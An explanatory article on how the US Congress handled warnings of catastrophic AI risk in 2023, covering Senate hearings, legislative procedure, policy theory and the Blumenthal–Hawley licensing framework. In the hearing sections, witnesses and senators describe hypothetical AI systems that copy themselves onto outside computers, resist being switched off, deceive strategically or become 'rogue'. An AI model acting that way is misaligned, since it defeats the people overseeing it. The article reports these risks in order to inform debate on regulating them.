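# How the US Congress took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023, and why no law followed

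## What opened in 2023, and what it takes for Congress to act on a warning

In 2023 the US Congress took up a warning that advanced artificial intelligence could kill people on a vast scale, or even end the human species. Senators discussed this in open hearings, and two of them, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring a government license for developers of the most powerful AI models. Congress did not pass a licensing law. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing their leaders for a vote, by then on a bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

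Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm that is hard to reverse. This could happen if someone misused a model, for instance to design a pathogen, or if humans lost control of the system. Extinction risk, which many writers call "existential risk", is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out. The distinction matters in politics because a senator can vote for safeguards against AI-designed pathogens without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

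### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described it as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", cautioned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense, and did not discuss extinction. Anyone with a browser, including legislators, could now try a capable language model. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023.

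The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, dated its open letter eight days later. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. Its reasons included propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

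The letter's call for a pause got the headlines, but a list further down was more usable for Congress. In it, the signatories asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. A legislature can do all of these things, but it would have to pass several different laws, and the letter included no draft of any of them.

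In mid-May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency at a Senate hearing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement could help them do so and show how many others shared the concern.

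Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed the statement, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies a pause would have stopped. So did Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement could attract such a wide range of people because it proposed no policy. A chief executive who wanted a license for the largest models and a physicist who wanted to halt them could both sign it, so the signatures are good evidence that serious people feared the outcome but very weak evidence that they agreed on a law.

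### A danger to everyone, or a race with China

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that reducing the risk "will require global action" and pointed to international cooperation on nuclear war as the model. This is the shared-threat framing, in which advanced AI endangers everyone, rivals included. On this view, the government's job is restraint. It should make developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps require a permit, and talk to Beijing. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists made this case together. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added that those who could not do this should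 not build at all.

In the rivalry framing, advanced AI is a contest with China that the government must win by spending more, moving faster and denying China key technology. In December 2023, senators met technology and defense executives behind closed doors to discuss national security. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists competition with China, funding and procurement, scaling up military AI, and "big bets" among the topics they covered.

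Plenty of people in Washington see AI as both a shared threat and a race with China. These views conflict over speed. Under a licensing regime, a developer may not build or release certain models without a permit that the government can withdraw. If the licensing process delays an American model by six months, someone who sees a shared threat thinks the rule is working as intended, while someone who sees a race thinks China has gained six months. Licensing is also harder for Congress to enact than funding, because it needs a new law, whereas a request for more AI money fits into the spending bills Congress writes every year.

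### From a warning to a law

A bill has to get past a long series of people to become law, and any of them can stop it, often by doing nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the sequence. Any senator can introduce a licensing bill, for example, and the Senate then normally refers it to the one committee whose subject predominates in the text. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, so the chair picks the few that will get a hearing or a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it.

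Hearings are the most visible part of this process, but they don't commit anyone to act. A committee can hold one without having a bill to consider, and the rules allow a bill to advance without one. The markup matters more because it ends with a vote on whether to report the bill to the full Senate. Reporting a bill takes a majority of the committee, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect to have that majority. Subcommittees may also hold hearings, but only a full committee can report a bill. A senator who chairs a subcommittee can therefore publicize a warning but still depend on a colleague for the next step.

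A reported bill goes onto a calendar, where many bills stay until they expire. To bring one to the Senate floor, the majority leader typically either asks for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, or moves to proceed to the bill. Senators can normally debate that motion, and then the bill, without limit. They can end debate through a procedure called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must agree. After cloture on a bill, the Senate can consider it for up to 30 more hours before the final vote, which requires only a simple majority. Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 51 seats in 2023, so a contested AI bill needed at least nine Republican votes and a leader willing to spend days of floor time on it.

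The bill then goes to the House, where Republicans had the majority in 2023. The majority's leaders generally decide which bills reach the floor. They send most through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For each of the others, the Rules Committee sets specific terms of debate, and the bill can then pass by a simple majority. The majority party holds nine of the committee's 13 seats. Both chambers must agree to identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The Congress that heard the warnings of 2023 ended on 3 January 2025, and its unfinished bills lapsed.

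Even a signed law may have no funding. Congress first enacts a measure that can create an agency or program and authorize funding for it, then a separate measure that provides the money (Heniff, *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*, 2012). The authorization is only "guidance to a future Congress" about funding, according to *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, a budget report on fiscal year 2021. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees, each working through 12 subcommittees, draft the appropriations acts that provide the money, usually for a single fiscal year. An agency generally cannot commit funds before Congress has appropriated them, or use them for purposes other than those Congress approved (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023).

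A licensing agency would therefore have to win over one set of gatekeepers to be created and another every year to keep operating. A research program inside an existing agency is easier to fund, because appropriators can add to an existing budget line. The $32 billion a year that headlined the Senate working group's May 2024 roadmap would likewise become available only if Congress wrote it into an appropriations act.

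### Policy windows and securitization

An idea can reach the agenda without being adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as the point at which decision-makers select one idea from among its competitors and formally make it public policy. The AI warning reached the agenda within months, and two theories help explain why it stopped there.

John Kingdon set out the better-known of them in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon pictured policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals developed by specialists inside and outside government, and politics, such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics coincide. Policy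 entrepreneurs, people who invest time and resources in a cause, try to join the streams during that period but usually fail. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anyone can exploit them, and that a solution may have to exist before a problem gets attention, since attention often shifts before officials can develop one.

That last point fits the spring of 2023 well. Just after Altman's testimony, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported a strong bipartisan appetite for new rules but little sign of work on how a licensing system would operate. This is one journalist's impression from one week. Still, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice did not publish *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter urging three concrete US policies, until October, seven months after the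 pause letter.

Windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that pushes an issue up the agenda. Solender observes that cross-party lawmaking in Congress revives most often during crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. The launch of ChatGPT was also sudden and visible, but it left no victims whose families could testify.

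A known weakness of Kingdon's scheme is that it can explain any outcome, since one can always say afterward that the window was open if a law passed and closed if it didn't. Cairney complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) that most scholars apply the scheme superficially. It is useful here only if one can show which stream was missing in 2023 with evidence other than the fact that no law passed.

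The other theory is securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) to explain how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that, in this theory, people make an issue a security matter by presenting it as an urgent question of survival. An actor declares that something poses an existential threat to a thing the community values, and demands urgent, exceptional measures. "Existential" is broader here than in the AI debate, because the thing under threat might be a state or an economy as well as a species. The declaration alone is only a "move", which the audience can reject. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's later definition, under which a move succeeds when it creates a shared understanding of the threat within a political community. E-International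 Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* takes up critics' objection that the original theory offers little on how audiences decide.

The extinction statement is close to a textbook securitizing move, since it presents humanity as under threat and compares the danger to nuclear war. The public may already have been receptive. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. For a licensing law, however, the audience that matters is committee chairs, a majority leader, 60 senators, House leaders and a president. They were also hearing a competing securitizing move, which presented America's lead over China as under threat and called for money and speed as the exceptional measures.

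The two theories can give different explanations for why no law followed. Kingdon's account fits better if senators believed the danger was real but had no workable bill to vote for. If they had a bill but didn't take the talk of extinction seriously, the better explanation is that the audience never accepted the threat.

### Which lasting home did the warning get?

Congress institutionalizes a concern by giving it a statute, an agency, a budget or a committee that lasts after attention fades. A statute counts if it is in force and requires developers or officials to address catastrophic risk. An agency counts if it has legal powers over the problem. An office that exists only by presidential order is a partial success at best, because the next president can close it.

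The budget test requires money that Congress has appropriated for reducing catastrophic risk, preferably year after year. Authorizations and recommended totals do not meet it. The written reports that accompany appropriations bills fall in between, because they generally do not bind agencies, though Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to heed them. A committee counts if it has jurisdiction over the subject, so that some group of members remains responsible for it after public attention fades. Hearings and working groups do not provide that. Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, was privately urging Democratic leaders in September 2026 to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House, according to Solender.

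Congress can provide some of these homes without the others. It can create an agency and underfund it, or fund safety research through an existing body without regulating anyone. Judging the 2023 warning therefore requires checking each of the four separately to see whether it obtained any of them.

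## What senators and witnesses said about extinction in the 2023 hearings

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In 2023 they held three hearings on regulating AI, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Some witnesses warned that AI could kill a great many people or escape human control, but most of the senators' questions were about jobs, elections, children, and what Congress had failed to do about social media.

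### 16 May: Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording of software trained on his speeches, which imitated his voice and read remarks written by ChatGPT. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice-cloning fraud among the harms that worried him. He said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Hawley wondered aloud whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but in a statement on the hearing that Fortune (2023) printed, he spoke of AI's implications for "elections, jobs, and security".

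Blumenthal already had jobs in mind when he began to question Altman. He read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," called that his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. This was a strange reading, since the remark was about human survival. Altman went along with it and talked at some length about employment, saying that GPT-4 does tasks rather than whole jobs and that the jobs of the future would be better. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, then spoke about retraining.

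The third witness, Gary Marcus, returned to the subject. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and added, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He still did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a statement that did. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley then asked whether language models could help campaigns manipulate voters.

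One other senator, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, brought up mass death that day. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman responded with the most concrete proposal of the hearing. He said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and that the agency could also revoke the license. He would write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit whether a model had met the standards.

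Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wanted to know which models such a law would cover. The easiest line to draw, Altman said, was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by ability. He gave two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate what people believe or do, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The second is a catastrophic risk in the plainest sense. The first is a worry about elections and advertising that most of the room already shared. (By May 2025 he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.)

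Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Lawmakers would define which uses are high-risk, apply the strictest rules to those, tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI, and make companies assess the impact of high-risk systems. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a model. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, and on licenses she conceded only "some of them, potentially, yes". Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not see how a rule about uses would work when the same tool can produce a joke or an election fraud. Loss of control makes this problem worse, because a system that escapes its developer is not being put to any use that a regulator could have listed.

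Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He also doubted that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise, and asked which agency could.

Marcus answered that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization and also an international one. He had proposed something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Altman supported the idea and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, arguing that the United States could set standards for others because of its influence over the supply of advanced chips. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, preferred the example of the UN's climate panel, which gave governments a common account of the facts even where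 they disagreed about what to do. When Durbin asked how an international body would get authority over everyone, Marcus said the question was above his pay grade.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause came up near the end and gained little support. Marcus had signed the letter, but told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather delay mass deployment until developers could make a case for safety. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he wanted audits and safety standards instead of a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal thought stopping outright would be dangerous while other countries moved ahead. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody was pausing, and Marcus agreed.

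### 25 July: extinction in the opening statement

Between the first and second hearings, the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, and Blumenthal's language changed. In his opening remarks at the July hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he spoke of "potentially even human extinction", which he said many experts besides the day's witnesses had raised. He described an AI that resists being turned off, or that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He wanted a regulatory agency that would also pay for research into countermeasures. A few minutes later he returned to his earlier theme, saying "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs", and called job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares too.

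The witnesses were much more specific than those in May. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term misuse of AI in science and engineering, and long-term threats to humanity from truly autonomous models. He focused on the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei said that some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, which helps keep the public safe. He said the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Asked later what Congress should do first, he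 told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026.

A legislature could act on this warning because it included a date, a mechanism and a test, and did not require anyone to believe that machines would have goals of their own. It was also an extrapolation by a company studying its own product, and the details of the study did not come out at the hearing. Amodei wanted every new model to pass a series of safety tests before release, with outside experts and government specialists among the testers. But he cautioned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without better measurement the process would be a rubber stamp.

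Yoshua Bengio talked about losing control of AI. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. A five-year timeline worried him most, because it would leave too little time to prepare. He said severe harm might come from people misusing a system, or from a system developing strategies at odds with human values without anyone intending it. He asked for licenses, much more safety research, and secure laboratories in several countries to work on defenses against "rogue AIs". He estimated that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100. He didn't explain how he reached that figure, so it is best taken as an indication of how much he thought regulation could do.

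Stuart Russell told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. He said his own research asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He described the core problem as people giving an AI system a fixed objective that is slightly wrong, which the system pursues anyway. He gave the example of social media companies, which trained algorithms to maximize clicks. The algorithms learned to do this by manipulating users and polarizing societies. Russell thought the problem was worse with language models because nobody knew what objectives they had absorbed.

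Russell proposed a kill switch that would have to be activated if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for offenses ranging from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons. Companies would have a strong reason to find out how their products worked, because they could not sell them again until they proved the fault would never recur. He thought this would move money into safety faster than public research could, since by his figures investors were putting about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget into general-purpose AI startups.

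Blumenthal, who asked the first questions, said that Congress must do something to control AI and that the time horizon was unimaginably short. He noted that it included the 2024 election. "Nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress," he said, and asked all three witnesses about threats to voting. They talked about deepfakes, watermarks and tailored propaganda.

Hawley went next and asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. According to press reports, Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly right. Hawley, who in his opening remarks had called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare", then asked what would happen if Google built Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake campaign videos and scammers who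 imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and musicians' rights. She told the witnesses that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman.

No senator asked about biological weapons or loss of control in that first round. Blumenthal returned to them in the second, under the heading of "superhuman AI". His examples were a machine that on its own develops a pandemic virus, decides that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminates Washington's water supply. He then asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a means of shutting a system down, and Amodei said this made a lot of sense. Hawley's second round covered chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for OpenAI.

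### 12 September: licenses, brakes and science fiction

By the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework, which included a licensing regime, and the witnesses were there to comment on it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed it. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he calls licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and argues that nobody should release a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, without a license, just as nobody may drive without one. He did not think a single agency could handle every harm. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI.

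Smith asked for brakes on any AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid or the water supply, like the circuit breaker in a house. He said this would keep the threats people worried about in the realm of science fiction. The rule is sensible for a power company, but it assumes that somebody has deliberately connected the dangerous system to the grid and that the brake will still work when it is needed. Bengio and Russell had been worried about systems that might act in places where nobody had deployed them.

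William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee, "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality." He argued that AI is a program that takes an input and produces an output, so it can do harm only if people connect the output to something harmful, and that they should put a human in between wherever the stakes are high. He accepted that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing, but he doubted that any country could control AI development alone, because the algorithms were public and other nations had alternatives to American hardware.

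Russell had given at least part of an answer to Dally in his July testimony. The click-maximizing algorithms he described did their damage through a harmless-looking list of things for a person to read. Blumenthal did not use this example. He replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true", then said that the fear was part of how people saw AI "whether it's fact-based or not", and asked how to counter the perception as well as prevent the reality. His reply turned a factual dispute between scientists into a question about public confidence. Dally repeated his advice to keep humans in the loop.

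Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the discussion too timid, but he was worried about surveillance and the power of companies, not extinction. He called transparency, work on bias and ethical principles "half measures" because they did not change companies' incentives. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care toward the people affected, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He also urged lawmakers to ask whether a given system should exist at all, which someone worried about extinction would also ask about a superhuman system.

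In his opening that day, Blumenthal returned to the exchange with Altman four months earlier, in which Marcus had pressed Altman to say what he was really afraid of. Blumenthal recalled asking Altman for his greatest fear, and went on, "I said my nightmare is the massive unemployment that could be created." He recounted the exchange as one about jobs and did not repeat Altman's answer.

### Why the questions went to familiar harms

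At the May hearing, 13 senators took 16 turns at questioning. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, senators named extinction or mass death in two of those turns, Blumenthal's first and Kennedy's. They brought up elections in six turns and social media or Section 230 in 11. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In July, three of nine turns included questions about catastrophic risk, but all three were Blumenthal's. Five senators asked questions in the first round in September, and again only Blumenthal asked about AI beyond human control.

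These counts cover only what senators raised, which is less than what they heard. In May, Altman brought up biological agents and self-copying models in answer to questions that had mentioned neither. But the experts did not always emphasize such risks. Marcus's opening statement in May was about lies, bad medical advice and elections. Near the end of the hearing he observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", adding that he did not think that was where things stood yet. Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and called this appropriate, though he wanted time for later risks as well. Blumenthal said he had talked with Altman privately and that the greater danger might be closer than many people realized.

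When a witness said that AI could go badly wrong, senators could ask well-informed questions about the harms they already worked on. Each had seven minutes for questions, or five in September. Klobuchar chaired the committee responsible for election rules and had a bill on AI in political advertising. Coons chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property and was planning hearings on patents and copyright. Blackburn represents Nashville's songwriters, and she and Blumenthal had spent nearly four years on harm to children online. Each of these senators had staff, a constituency and often a draft bill for the familiar harm, but none had a bill on models that copy themselves. Senators did not have to be cynical to turn to familiar harms, and Blumenthal, who plainly took extinction seriously by July, did so as much as anyone.

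Senators of both parties cited social media as a warning. Congress had given the platforms legal protection and then left them alone, and the senators now regarded the results as a disaster for children. Durbin reminded the May hearing that his committee had just approved four bills on the online abuse of children without a dissenting vote, after almost two decades of waiting. The senators concluded that Congress should act before an industry grows too powerful to regulate, and should not rely on companies' promises to behave. Blumenthal said at the same hearing that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and now had an obligation to meet it on AI.

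The comparison with social media was a strong reason to hurry, but it is a weaker guide to what the law should contain. Altman told Klobuchar that AI was not social media and needed a different response. Social media does harm over years and in public, so a law passed ten years late can still help the next group of children. Congress may have no second chance if it acts late on an engineered pandemic, which is the argument for testing models before release.

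Hawley came close to this argument in September, though he did not mention extinction. When Smith told him that Microsoft was increasingly able to learn from the experience of real people, Hawley replied, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." He objected to learning from failures when children would suffer the consequences. Smith then said that technology needs real users and that Microsoft was fixing faults within hours or days, but Hawley still saw this as acting after the fact. The objection is stronger when everyone would suffer the consequences, but Hawley used it to ask Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its chatbot.

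### Did translation help the case for a law?

One view is that the warning gained support only because it was translated into familiar regulatory terms. In May, Graham argued for licensing without mentioning superhuman machines. He said that people can't build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and that even a ladder has to meet standards. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency", and Booker leaned the same way. The July hearing had the most explicit testimony on catastrophe but drew only five senators, though this is weak evidence for the view because many members were traveling that day.

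Amodei made the best practical argument for this view. He described testing and auditing to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a scaffolding. If the government starts by testing models for one thing, it can later test for many others, from misinformation to biological weapons to models that replicate on their own. A senator who votes for testing because of deepfakes would therefore also help create a system that could test for these other dangers.

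The opposite view is that familiar harms lead to different laws than extinction does, and an exchange between Hirono and Altman in May supports it. Altman had said that companies should have to label AI-generated images. Hirono pointed out that this did not require an entire licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the far more powerful systems that might follow. If that is right, a senator who talks about deepfakes instead of extinction can still argue for labels but has dropped the main reason for licensing.

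Other senators also proposed remedies suited to familiar harms. Welch's agency would have dealt with privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation, on social media as well as AI. Hawley distrusted agencies because he thought the industries they regulate usually end up controlling them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman. Lawsuits are a reasonable remedy for people who receive false medical advice from a chatbot, and the threat of them may make companies careful. They do much less about a harm that could bankrupt any defendant and leave few survivors to bring a case.

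Most of the bills that senators described at the hearings also addressed more immediate harms than extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal's first bill, introduced in June, would have denied AI companies Section 230 protection. On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley and two colleagues introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The exception was the licensing framework from Hawley and Blumenthal, who had presided over all three hearings.

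The second view is stronger on this evidence. Translation did persuade senators of both parties that Congress had to act on AI, and the transcripts can't show whether a blunter argument about extinction would have won over more of them or put them off. But Amodei's scaffolding helps with catastrophic risk only if someone tests the models before release and can block their release, and very little of what senators said about jobs, children or elections required that. In the terms of securitization theory, much of the audience accepted that the matter was urgent but wanted to protect something else.

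In May, Kennedy had asked about a technology that might kill everyone. At the September hearing, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that most senators knew little more than that AI could greatly improve people's lives "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He expected Congress to take small steps, such as the bill he had drafted with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, which would tell consumers when a robot had produced what they were looking at and who owned the robot.

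## How the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework would have worked

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for a US AI Act on 8 September 2023, four days before the third hearing. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The one-page outline has headings and aims but no definitions, deadlines or sums of money, so Congress could not have voted on it as it stood. It also has nothing on extinction, pandemics or loss of human control, although Blumenthal had spoken of all three in July.

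### The five parts

An independent oversight body would run the licensing regime, which is the first part of the framework. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal applies the regime to companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and to those whose models serve in "high-risk situations", for which its example is facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing it. The body would also report on AI's economic effects, such as its effects on employment. Blumenthal told the September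 hearing that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers", but it mentions employment only in this reporting duty.

The framework covers GPT-4 and facial recognition for different reasons. A general-purpose model might do almost anything, so the government would examine it before anyone knew all its uses. Facial recognition is a known use that raises concerns about surveillance. Only the wording on general-purpose models bears on catastrophic risk, and few companies were building such models in 2023. The wording on high-risk situations could have covered many more firms, and a small agency might have spent most of its time on them.

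The second part is legal accountability. The oversight body could take action against AI companies, and private citizens could sue them, when their models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. It would also directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people who had not consented, AI-generated child abuse material, and election interference, all of which had already appeared. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed the framework but urged Congress to go further. The group wanted developers to pay for any damage above $100 million, without proof of carelessness. It also wanted victims to be able to sue the developer when the criminal who misused a model had no money.

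In the third part, on national security and international competition, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other limits on sending advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. This is the rivalry framing, and the outline proposes no agreements with rivals. Blumenthal took a broader view at the September hearing, where he compared AI to nuclear technology, on which the United States cooperates with some adversaries on safety while denying them help with their weapons. The Center for AI Policy also made a safety argument for export controls, reasoning that if the breakthroughs stay in America, a small number of developers can more easily agree not to race each other.

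The fourth part, transparency, would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI, and providers would have to mark deepfakes. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and significant incidents.

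The last part protects consumers and children. People would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would also need "safety brakes". At the hearings this phrase meant a way to shut a system down, but the outline's examples are notice that AI is making a decision and a right to human review. These measures would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop a machine that resists being turned off, which Blumenthal had described in July.

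### Taking a new model through the system

A company planning a model stronger than GPT-4 in 2024 would first have needed to know whether the law covered it. The outline mentions GPT-4 only as an example and has no threshold for computing power or ability. At the September hearing, Ossoff asked whether the law should apply to the most powerful models of the moment or to every model above a fixed line. A line that moves up with the frontier would exempt last year's models even if they are still dangerous, while a fixed line would give the agency more models to examine every year. Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that many people were still working on the question. He also imagined an academic's open-source model that a threshold based on computing power would miss, one that does four things well where GPT-4 does 10,000, but that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus.

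The company would then register with the new, independent body the senators wanted. They had not decided whether this body would stand alone or sit inside a department, who would appoint its leaders, how many people it would employ or what it would cost. They also had not decided when a developer would have to register. Smith suggested that developers might tell an authority when a training run begins and ends, so that officials could follow the work as they follow the building of a new airliner. The timing of registration matters for loss of control because a model that can copy itself to outside computers might do so before its developer asks for permission to sell it.

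Read literally, the outline requires a company to have a testing program but not to pass a test. It doesn't list dangerous abilities to test for, set a safety standard or require outside testers. A company could satisfy the wording by checking its model only for rude answers and filing the results. The Center for AI Policy wanted developers to submit analyses of how well a model can write malware, design biological weapons, replicate on its own and strategically deceive people. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that someone has to define safety, responsibility and harm before the government can license AI companies.

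The body could then audit the company. To do this well, its staff would need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the working model. The outline lets the body conduct audits but doesn't list what a company must hand over. Hiring would also be hard, because many of the people able to examine a frontier model work for the companies that build them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help protect the body from industry capture but would leave it fewer people to hire.

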